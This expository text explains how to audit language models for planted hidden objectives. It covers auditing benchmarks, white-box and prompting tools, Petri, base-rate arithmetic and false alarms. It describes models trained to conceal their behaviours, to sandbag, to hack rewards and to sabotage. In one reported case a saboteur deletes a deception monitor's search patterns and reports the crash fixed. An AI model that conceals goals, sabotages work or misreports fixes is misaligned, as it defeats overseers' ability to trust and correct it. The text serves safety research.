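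These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained targets with the milder concealment training. On demonstration-trained targets with the same concealment training, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the more effective concealment training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained targets and 3.8 points on demonstration-trained targets.

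The likely reason is that the sparse features, logit lens and oracle all examine activations on a fixed set of 50 general questions, such as what the model's goal is. A target trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may associate such a question with their contents. But a target trained only on demonstrations has learned what to do when legislation comes up, and a question about goals may not activate anything related to legislation. None of the white-box tools helped to find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, which fits this explanation.

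The tools helped the agent most when the target was sceptical of AI regulation. On the document-trained version with milder concealment training, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. Sparse features about AI governance prompted it to ask about policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with either batch prefilling or batch text completion, without access to the target's internals.

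Oracles also have faults. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, describe existing ones as vague and prone to making things up, and their improved training raised accuracy only slightly. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on the activations of models that were hiding a word could become unable to report that word, which is a reason not to train an oracle on the target under audit. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that oracles have not yet given auditing agents a clear advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that even when a tool helps an agent find planted behaviours, it is unclear whether it would help with behaviours that arose naturally.

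A test on narrower targets had more mixed results. For *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of a small Llama model to give biased answers to medical exam questions. Some favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. An agent based on Gemma 4 investigated 163 of these models, starting from ten answers that showed the bias. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but for the age bias, steering towards honesty lowered the average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

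Success without white-box tools correlated strongly with whether the target's written reasoning mentioned the bias (rank correlation 0.79). Part of that correlation may reflect differences between the three biases rather than between individual models. Still, it suggests that asking the target to explain its reasoning on many cases, and reading the explanations, is an easy first step. White-box tools add more when the reasoning doesn't mention the bias.

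### Descriptions are easier to find than habits

Batch text completion, the best tool, found the planted behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained targets with the milder concealment training and 82.6% of runs on those with the more effective kind. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the demonstration-trained half of the benchmark. Most of its lead over the other tools therefore comes from the document-trained half.

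The hardest group combined demonstrations with the more effective concealment training. The average success rate across all tool sets was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none of the 12 beat it by more than 2.1 points.

Text completion can reveal a target's behaviour if the target was trained on documents describing it, because a language model can reproduce text from its training. When the target continues a plain-text report about an AI model, it may write something close to one of those documents, including the description of its own behaviour. Demonstrations contain no such description. A target trained on 3,000 conversations with flattering answers has learned to flatter, but none of those conversations includes a statement like "this model flatters users".

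This explanation fits the earlier finding that, even before concealment training, document-trained targets admitted their behaviour far more often than demonstration-trained ones. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) take this as a sign that models trained on demonstrations have little access to a description of what they learned. If so, better questioning won't help much, and an agent has to work out the behaviour from examples of it. As with the truncated weights, the lower rates are the better guide to an ordinary audit.

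### Evidence that the agent fails to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigation, by passing its output directly to a model that made ten guesses. Some tools that did well on this test made little difference to the investigator's performance or made it worse. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap*, and the transcripts show three causes.

Agents often don't use the tools they are given. In two thirds of the runs that offered manual text completion, the agent never tried it. On behaviours that the batch version reliably exposed in document-trained targets, agents with the manual version succeeded only about 15% of the time. With prefilling, they tended to begin the target's answer with words it would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose. Much of the batch tools' advantage comes from not leaving these decisions to the agent.

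A tool can also draw the agent away from a better line of inquiry. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the target about a third as many messages as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agent used its messages to test ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. Honesty steering did more damage because it made targets admit to faults they didn't have. The agent noticed that the steered and unsteered answers differed and looked for an explanation. On the easiest group of targets, Petri's summaries lowered the agent's score by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

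The remaining difficulty is turning a clue into the right hypothesis. One target, when given a programming problem that can't be solved, writes code that just returns the expected test results. Its active sparse features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That clue is strong in hindsight, but the agents responded to it with general questions about puzzles and code. Another target becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this explicitly, but agents still mistook it for sycophancy.

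These failures come from one fairly small 2025 model with a limited budget. Current models are much better at long tasks, and a stronger investigator would probably use its tools more persistently and form better hypotheses. It could help less when the target's behaviour never appears in any tool's output. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents improve.

Better tools can raise the same agent's success rate. The *AuditBench* agent succeeded in 59% of runs with an introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool tested. Those runs appear to predate the retraining of the targets, so the 59% can't be compared directly with the 58.0% for batch text completion. The adapter requires hundreds of labelled fine-tuned copies of the target's base model, which few auditors have.

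### Petri and the evidence lost in summaries

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025. It starts from short instructions called seeds, each describing a situation to explore. An auditing model uses each seed to hold a multi-turn conversation with the target, and a judge model scores the transcript for worrying or bizarre behaviour.

In *AuditBench*, Petri ran its 106 default seeds three times on each target, and the investigator could read the 50 highest-scoring transcripts. Most of the seeds are about opportunities for serious sabotage, which has little to do with the planted behaviours. The summaries raised success from 17 of 64 runs to 41 on a target that agrees with users even when they are wrong, but success fell from 60 of 64 to 37 on the animal welfare target. A developer who uses Petri on a narrow model should therefore write seeds about that model's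 actual job.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Petri together with a human auditor. They took five versions of an internal Claude model and trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Within two hours, a researcher had correctly classified all five models. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the others.

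Petri's own report identified only one saboteur. The judge had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, including cases where the model wrote that it intended to do harm. This evidence disappeared when Petri combined the transcripts into a report and average scores. The two harmless models also misbehaved in minor ways, so their averages were similar to those of two saboteurs.

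An average can hide a few very high scores. Suppose that 10 of 2,000 transcripts get the maximum score of 10 for sabotage and the rest average 3. The overall average is 3.035, a difference too small to notice. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

### Choosing tools, runs and a way to combine reports

An auditor who has the training data should let the agent search it first. All three teams with the data won the auditing game, and Anthropic's agents relied on semantic search in the same game. Searches work better when the agent has a list of odd behaviours to look for, so a short ordinary chat with the target beforehand helps. After the search, the batch prompting tools are the best choice, since they need no access to the target's internals and did best on *AuditBench*. White-box tools are worth adding when the target was trained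 on descriptive documents or when prompting has found nothing.

It is probably better to give different tools to different agents than to give one agent everything. *AuditBench* did not test combinations, but its results for Petri show how a second source of evidence can crowd out the first. Suppose an auditor can afford two runs and doesn't know whether the target cares too much about animal welfare or defers too much to users. If runs are independent and succeed at the rates reported above, the chances that at least one succeeds are:

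| Two runs | Animal welfare | Deference to users |
|---|---|---|
| Both with chat alone | 99.6% | 46% |
| Both with Petri's summaries | 82% | 87% |
| One of each | 97% | 74% |

Two runs with the same tools do better than a mixed pair on one behaviour and worse on the other. The mixed pair avoids the worst result in the table, the 46% chance of finding deference with chat alone. Two runs with Petri's summaries would be even safer for these two behaviours, but across all 14 the summaries did worse than chat alone, and an auditor can't know in advance which tool suits the target.

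As with random mazes, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success depends on how often a single run succeeds. At *AuditBench*'s average success rate of 35.5% for chat alone, an auditor needs seven runs, and at the auditing game's 13%, 22. But no single target has the average rate. On the target that is sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone succeeded once in 16 runs. At that rate an auditor would need 47 runs, whereas two runs with an activation oracle would give a 98% chance of at least one success. After about five runs with one tool, trying a different tool is usually a better use of money than a sixth run. Researchers who want to compare success rates need more runs. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used 30 sessions per model with the *AuditBench* investigator.

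Five runs with each of four tools would produce 200 guesses, so the auditor also needs a way to combine them. A language model can merge guesses that mean the same thing and count how many runs proposed each one. The auditor shouldn't use this count to decide which guesses to keep, because a behaviour that only one tool can expose will appear in only a few runs, and a misleading tool can produce the same wrong guess many times. For each distinct guess, the combined report should include the transcript with the strongest evidence, and a person should read that transcript. Guesses that still look plausible can then go through the blind test on new prompts already described for fine-tuned models.

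The auditor should also run the same agents on the original model, without telling them which model they have. Prasanna and colleagues found that a model with no planted behaviour often invents a goal, such as keeping users engaged, when pressed to name one. With their most direct prompt, a model trained only on a harmless model's answers appeared to confess to two of the *AuditBench* behaviours, emotional bonding and self-promotion, in up to 16.5% of its answers. If the agents report user engagement as a hidden goal just as often for the original model, the auditor has no reason to blame the fine-tuning.

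## How far to trust an audit's result

Suppose an agent investigates a model fine-tuned on customer-service transcripts and reports a serious proxy objective. Whether to believe the report depends on how good the agent is at finding such proxies, how often it reports one in models that have none, and what fraction of models of this kind have one (the *base rate*).

### From a report to a probability

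Take a recall of 58%, the success rate of the best tool on *AuditBench*. Assume that 2% of targets have a serious proxy and that the audit wrongly flags 5% of sound targets. The 2% and the 5% are assumptions, not measurements. Among 10,000 targets, the results would be:

| | Serious proxy | No serious proxy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 116 | 490 | 606 |
| Clean report | 84 | 9,310 | 9,394 |

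Of the 606 alarms, 116 (19%) are correct. Most are false even though the audit rarely flags a sound target, because there are 49 sound targets for every faulty one. After a clean report, the chance of a serious proxy is 84 in 9,394, or about 0.9%, a little under half the chance before the audit.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a serious proxy by

recall / false positive rate = 0.58 / 0.05 = 11.6,

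and a clean report multiplies them by

(1 − recall) / (1 − false positive rate) = 0.42 / 0.95 ≈ 0.44.

Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Base rate | Recall | False positive rate | Chance that an alarm is right | Risk after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 58% | 5% | 19% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 58% | 1% | 54% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 58% | 20% | 6% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 22% | 5% | 8% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 58% | 5% | 74% | 10% |

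A lower false positive rate makes alarms much more believable but hardly changes how far to trust a clean report, which depends mainly on recall. The 22% in the fourth row is the average on *AuditBench*'s hardest group of models. The base rate matters for both results, and a developer who has already found a suspicious cue in the training data should assume one well above 2%.

A 19% chance of a serious fault is a good reason to test the model further, but not to scrap it. Suppose a follow-up test on new prompts confirms 80% of real faults and 5% of false alarms. About 93 real faults and 25 false alarms would pass, so 79% of confirmed alarms would be real. This assumes that the follow-up's errors are independent of the original audit's. If the follow-up repeats a misreading that caused half of the original false alarms, about 257 false alarms would pass, and only 27% of confirmed alarms would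 be real.

Repeated clean reports are also weaker evidence than they seem, because some faults are much harder to find than others. If every faulty target had a 58% chance of detection in each run, five clean runs would reduce the risk of a fault from 2% to about 0.03%. If instead half of the faulty targets had a 96% chance and half had a 20% chance, which also averages 58%, five clean runs would leave a risk of 0.43%. That is more than ten times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the hard faults.

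### False alarms can only be counted on sound models

A benchmark in which every target has a planted objective can't be used to measure a false positive rate, because it has no sound targets to flag by mistake. *AuditBench*'s agent would probably submit a list of faults even for a sound model, because Sheshadri and colleagues told it that the target has a planted fault and encouraged it to submit close to the maximum of ten candidates, including the weaker ones.

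An experiment in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* shows how an auditor can be misled without fault-free models for comparison. The researchers had five small models with a hidden fault, such as leaving out obvious risks, and a matching control for each. They tried ten techniques for eliciting the fault, including prefilling the model's answers. A judge model read 100 answers per model for each technique and found the fault about as often in the controls as in the faulty models. An auditor who had tested only the faulty models could have wrongly concluded that the techniques had exposed the fault.

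Harmless quirks can also lead auditors to flag sound models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an auditing team had to work out which of five models were concealing their abilities. Some of the sound models had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. In the first phase, the team flagged all three sound models and missed one of the two that were concealing their abilities. It had flagged no sound models in an easier practice game. The opposing team designed the harder set to mislead, so this result doesn't show how often ordinary audits raise false alarms, and Taylor and colleagues say that ten models are too few to estimate rates. But an auditor who tests only control models without such quirks will probably underestimate the false positive rate.

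Supporting the assumed 5% false-alarm rate would take many more controls. By the same arithmetic as for random mazes, an auditor needs to test 59 sound models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 1%. If the 59 were all copies of one model, fine-tuned on similar harmless data, the result would apply only to that kind of model.

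### Three saboteurs and two harmless models

In Anthropic's January 2026 test, a researcher using Petri correctly identified three openly sabotaging versions of Claude and cleared two harmless ones.

Five models are too few to establish the audit's recall or its false positive rate. An audit with recall *r* would catch all three saboteurs with probability *r*³, which is 5% when *r* is 0.37, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on recall is 37%. An audit with false positive rate *f* would clear both harmless models with probability (1 − *f*)², which is 5% when *f* is 0.78, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is 78%. However, someone tossing a coin for each model would match the audit's five correct verdicts only 3% of the time.

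The harmless models also affected how hard the test was. One had extra training on internal company knowledge and the other on documents based on the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude. Both misbehaved more than the public version of Claude. Treutlein and colleagues note that if the harmless models had behaved as well as the public version, average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs.

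The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur, but he knew he was sorting saboteurs from harmless models. If he started by giving each model an even chance, reaching 97% means the evidence multiplied the odds by about 32. If he had started from 2%, the same evidence would have raised the probability to only about 40%.

But some of the transcripts would be alarming at any base rate. When asked to repair a crashing program that monitored other models for signs of deception, one saboteur deleted the patterns the program searched for and reported the problem fixed. Another wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues caution that such admissions may result from how they trained the models. Actions like deleting the patterns are better evidence, because anyone can check what the code did.

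### Planted faults and natural ones

Recall measured on planted faults applies to natural faults only if the two kinds are about equally easy to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the planting method matters. They gave each small language model one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each habit in several ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

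The planted habits were harder to find in some models than in others. An investigating model using activation oracles was right 41% of the time on average. It was right 11% of the time for models that had picked up the habit during a rerun of their normal preference training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise, and 16% of the time for models that had learned it by imitating the answers of another model with a planted habit. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so these gaps are probably not random variation between training runs.

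If a real audit had a recall of 11%, with the same assumed 2% prior risk and 5% false-alarm rate, a clean report would lower the risk only from 2% to 1.9%, and an alarm would be right 4% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because the study's models had about a billion parameters, the habits were harmless, and the study compared white-box tools rather than the batch prompting that did best on *AuditBench*. They are still a good reason to treat recall as depending on both the tool and the kind of training. Diluting the planted data with ordinary text does not reliably make a test more realistic. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, dilution lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

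Planting can also make a fault harder to find by damaging the model. Wang and colleagues, who planted the medical biases, examined an earlier collection of models that follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. Training had taught these models to reply with a single "yes" or "no", and one of them gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. Wang and colleagues also tested 19 models from the study of baking, food and submarines, and the logit lens exposed a habit more easily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). They reviewed 11 earlier projects that had planted faults in models, and none had fully reported whether the models could still hold an ordinary conversation.

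Crude planting can make a fault easier to find by leaving traces that a natural fault wouldn't, as narrow training often does. It can also make the fault harder to find by breaking abilities the auditor relies on. Nobody knows which effect is larger for a given benchmark, so the 58% could be too high or too low for natural faults. It is more likely to be too high for a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that objectives with narrow triggers escaped black-box audits when the auditors didn't know what to look for.

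### Ten guesses and a judge that knows the answer

Each *AuditBench* run can make up to ten guesses. If every run used all ten and at most one was right, a success rate of 58% would mean that about 6% of the guesses were right. Some of the others may describe real faults, since Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks the original Llama model already had. But a developer who receives such a list has no answer key, so they have to test each guess.

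Follow-up tests can also produce false alarms. If an audit of a sound model produces ten wrong guesses, and each has a 5% chance of passing a follow-up test, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. A Bonferroni correction would prevent most of these false alarms, but it also makes real faults harder to confirm, so the complete audit's recall will be below 58%.

The judge that marks the guesses sees a description of the planted behaviour, which no real auditor has. This can help it recognise a correct guess in unfamiliar wording, but it can also lead it to accept a vague guess because it could fit the description. Sheshadri and colleagues told the judge not to accept general observations. Even a careful judge makes occasional mistakes, and allowing ten guesses gives it more chances to make one. If it wrongly accepts 1% of wrong guesses, a run with ten wrong guesses will pass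 almost 10% of the time, and a measured rate of 58% would correspond to a true rate of about 54%.

Researchers can measure how often false matches occur by scoring the guesses for one target against the planted behaviour of another, so that any match is a mistake. Szablewski and colleagues ran a check of this kind and found very few false matches for activation oracles.

### Faults that the auditor shares

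Planted faults are usually behaviours that the auditor doesn't share, such as bringing up submarines or defending the dignity of household objects, which stand out to almost any other model. Natural faults often come from web text and preference data that many developers use, so the auditor may have learned the same faults and overlook them, just as a judge can share a reward model's bias. Recall measured on planted faults would then overestimate the auditor's recall on faults it shares.

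Choosing an auditor from another company should help somewhat. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer, or built on the same architecture, make more of the same mistakes. But models from different companies may still share too many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

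The effect on a panel of judges is easy to calculate. If each judge's error has a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* judges has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ) / *n*.

Averaging the scores of three judges whose errors are independent reduces the error variance to 0.33 of a single judge's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, the variance only falls to 0.85, so three models are barely better than one, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.77. That correlation comes from older models' forecasting errors and may be different for judging transcripts. Newer models won't necessarily be more independent, though. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that more capable models were more similar to each other, that this trend was strongest among models trained to follow instructions, and that harder questions explained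 little of it.

Nor can an auditor find a shared error by studying the judges' scores. Suppose that judge *i* gives an answer the score

*s*ᵢ = *q* + *c* + *e*ᵢ,

where *q* is the answer's true quality, *c* is an error that all the judges share, and *e*ᵢ is the judge's own error. Averaging many judges removes the *e*ᵢ terms but leaves *q* + *c*. An excellent answer that the judges underrate and a mediocre answer that they rate correctly can have identical scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) states the general result: without further assumptions, the judges' scores can't identify an error common to them all. The auditor needs outside evidence, such as a maths problem with a known answer, a program that either runs or doesn't, or a person's judgment.

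People's judgments can also help correct errors that someone has already thought of. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* offers a statistical model that estimates biases, such as a preference for long answers or for the judge's own model family, alongside the result the researchers want to measure. Such a model can adjust only for the biases its users include. *BiasScope* uses a language model to search for unknown ones. Even strong judges were wrong more than half the time on a deliberately harder benchmark based on that search. Because of that difficulty, the result doesn't show how often judges err in general.

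Shared faults affect benchmark scores too. *AuditBench*'s targets are based on Llama, but the agent, the judge and the models that generated the training data are all versions of Claude. If the agent and the judge misinterpret a behaviour in the same way, the judge may accept a wrong guess, which would inflate recall. Benign controls can also distort scores, because researchers call a control sound when they know of no fault in it. If the auditor finds a real fault that they overlooked, it will count as a false alarm. Having a person or another developer's model judge the disputed cases would help with both problems.

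### Natural faults that other evidence confirmed

Audits have found some naturally occurring faults that later evidence supported. For example, a large automated search for revealing prompts found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* then tested all three behaviours by a different method. The researchers trained copies of the model on blatant examples of each behaviour, but let only a small, random share of the trainable numbers change. They expected a model to need less change to show a habit it already has. They divided the score after this restricted training by the score after unrestricted training. With 5% of the numbers free to change, the ratio was 0.64 for the false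 claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

The agreement between searching for prompts and retraining a model is encouraging because the two methods are likely to fail for different reasons. However, the researchers knew in advance which behaviour the search had found. Safety training also normally discourages anger and drug recommendations, so the model may have been slow to learn them for that reason and not because it lacked the habit. A better comparison would be similar false claims that the search had failed to find. The paper doesn't establish the method's false positive or false negative rate.

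A general model helped find out why ChatGPT mentioned goblins so often, though people were the first to notice that something was wrong. After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a check of its verbal habits showed that "goblin" had become 175% more common. The coding agent Codex later helped OpenAI compare training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the "Nerdy" personality was higher for answers that mentioned the creatures.

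Other evidence supports that explanation. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, as one would expect if the rewarded habit was spreading. Mentions also fell in GPT-5.4 after the company retired the personality, but this is weaker evidence about the reward because retiring the personality also removed instructions that encouraged playful language. A search of later training data showed that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

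We can't calculate recall for natural faults in either case, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. Auditors could estimate it roughly with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one audit finds 12 confirmed faults in a group of models, a separate audit finds 10, and 6 appear in both. The first audit found 6 of the second one's 10, which suggests that its recall is 60% and that there are about 20 faults in total. If both audits tend to find the same easy faults, the true recall is lower, so the two audits should use methods and auditing models that are as different as possible.

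### The same target with different instructions

An audit's result can also depend on details of the set-up unrelated to the target. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test two models for reward hacking in coding tasks. They ran the audits with two auditing models and varied the background material the auditor received. Three judges scored each conversation from 1 to 10.

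When the auditor could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, the reward hacking score rose for all four combinations of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the increase, so the auditor had probably learned more about how to provoke reward hacking than about this target. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered one score from 4.8 to 1.3. A developer who ran only one version of the audit could have concluded that the target rarely cheated or that it cheated often, depending on the version.

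A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, since a scenario that provokes cheating may be unlike anything the target will meet in use. A low score can mean the test failed. In one run, the auditing model wrote its commands as ordinary text, so no audit took place, and the run received the lowest possible score. Slater and colleagues found only moderate agreement between the judges, from 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Repeating an audit with the same instructions would miss most of these problems, so a replication should change the auditing model, its background material and the judge.

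### A checklist for reading an audit report

| Item | What to look for | How it affects the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether the auditor had the training data, the weights and the version from before fine-tuning, or only the target's answers | With answers alone, a clean result applies mainly to the kinds of prompts tested |
| Tests run | The tools, instructions, number of runs and number of suspicions tested, including runs that failed or that a model refused | A failed run can look like a clean one, and many untested suspicions can make a false alarm look like a discovery |
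| Planted controls | Recall on copies of the same original model with known faults, planted in more than one way, and the number of guesses allowed | Recall from other models or other kinds of training is only a rough guide |
| Benign controls | How many sound models the auditor examined under the same instructions, how many it flagged, and whether some had harmless oddities | Even a perfect record on fewer than 59 can't support a false positive rate below 5% |
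| Replication | Whether the finding held on new inputs, with a different auditing model and set-up, and when a person read the transcripts | Repeating the same set-up can repeat the same mistake |
| What the auditor did not search | Languages, topics, rare conditions and earlier training stages left out, and faults the auditor may share | The risk from these stays about where it was before the audit |
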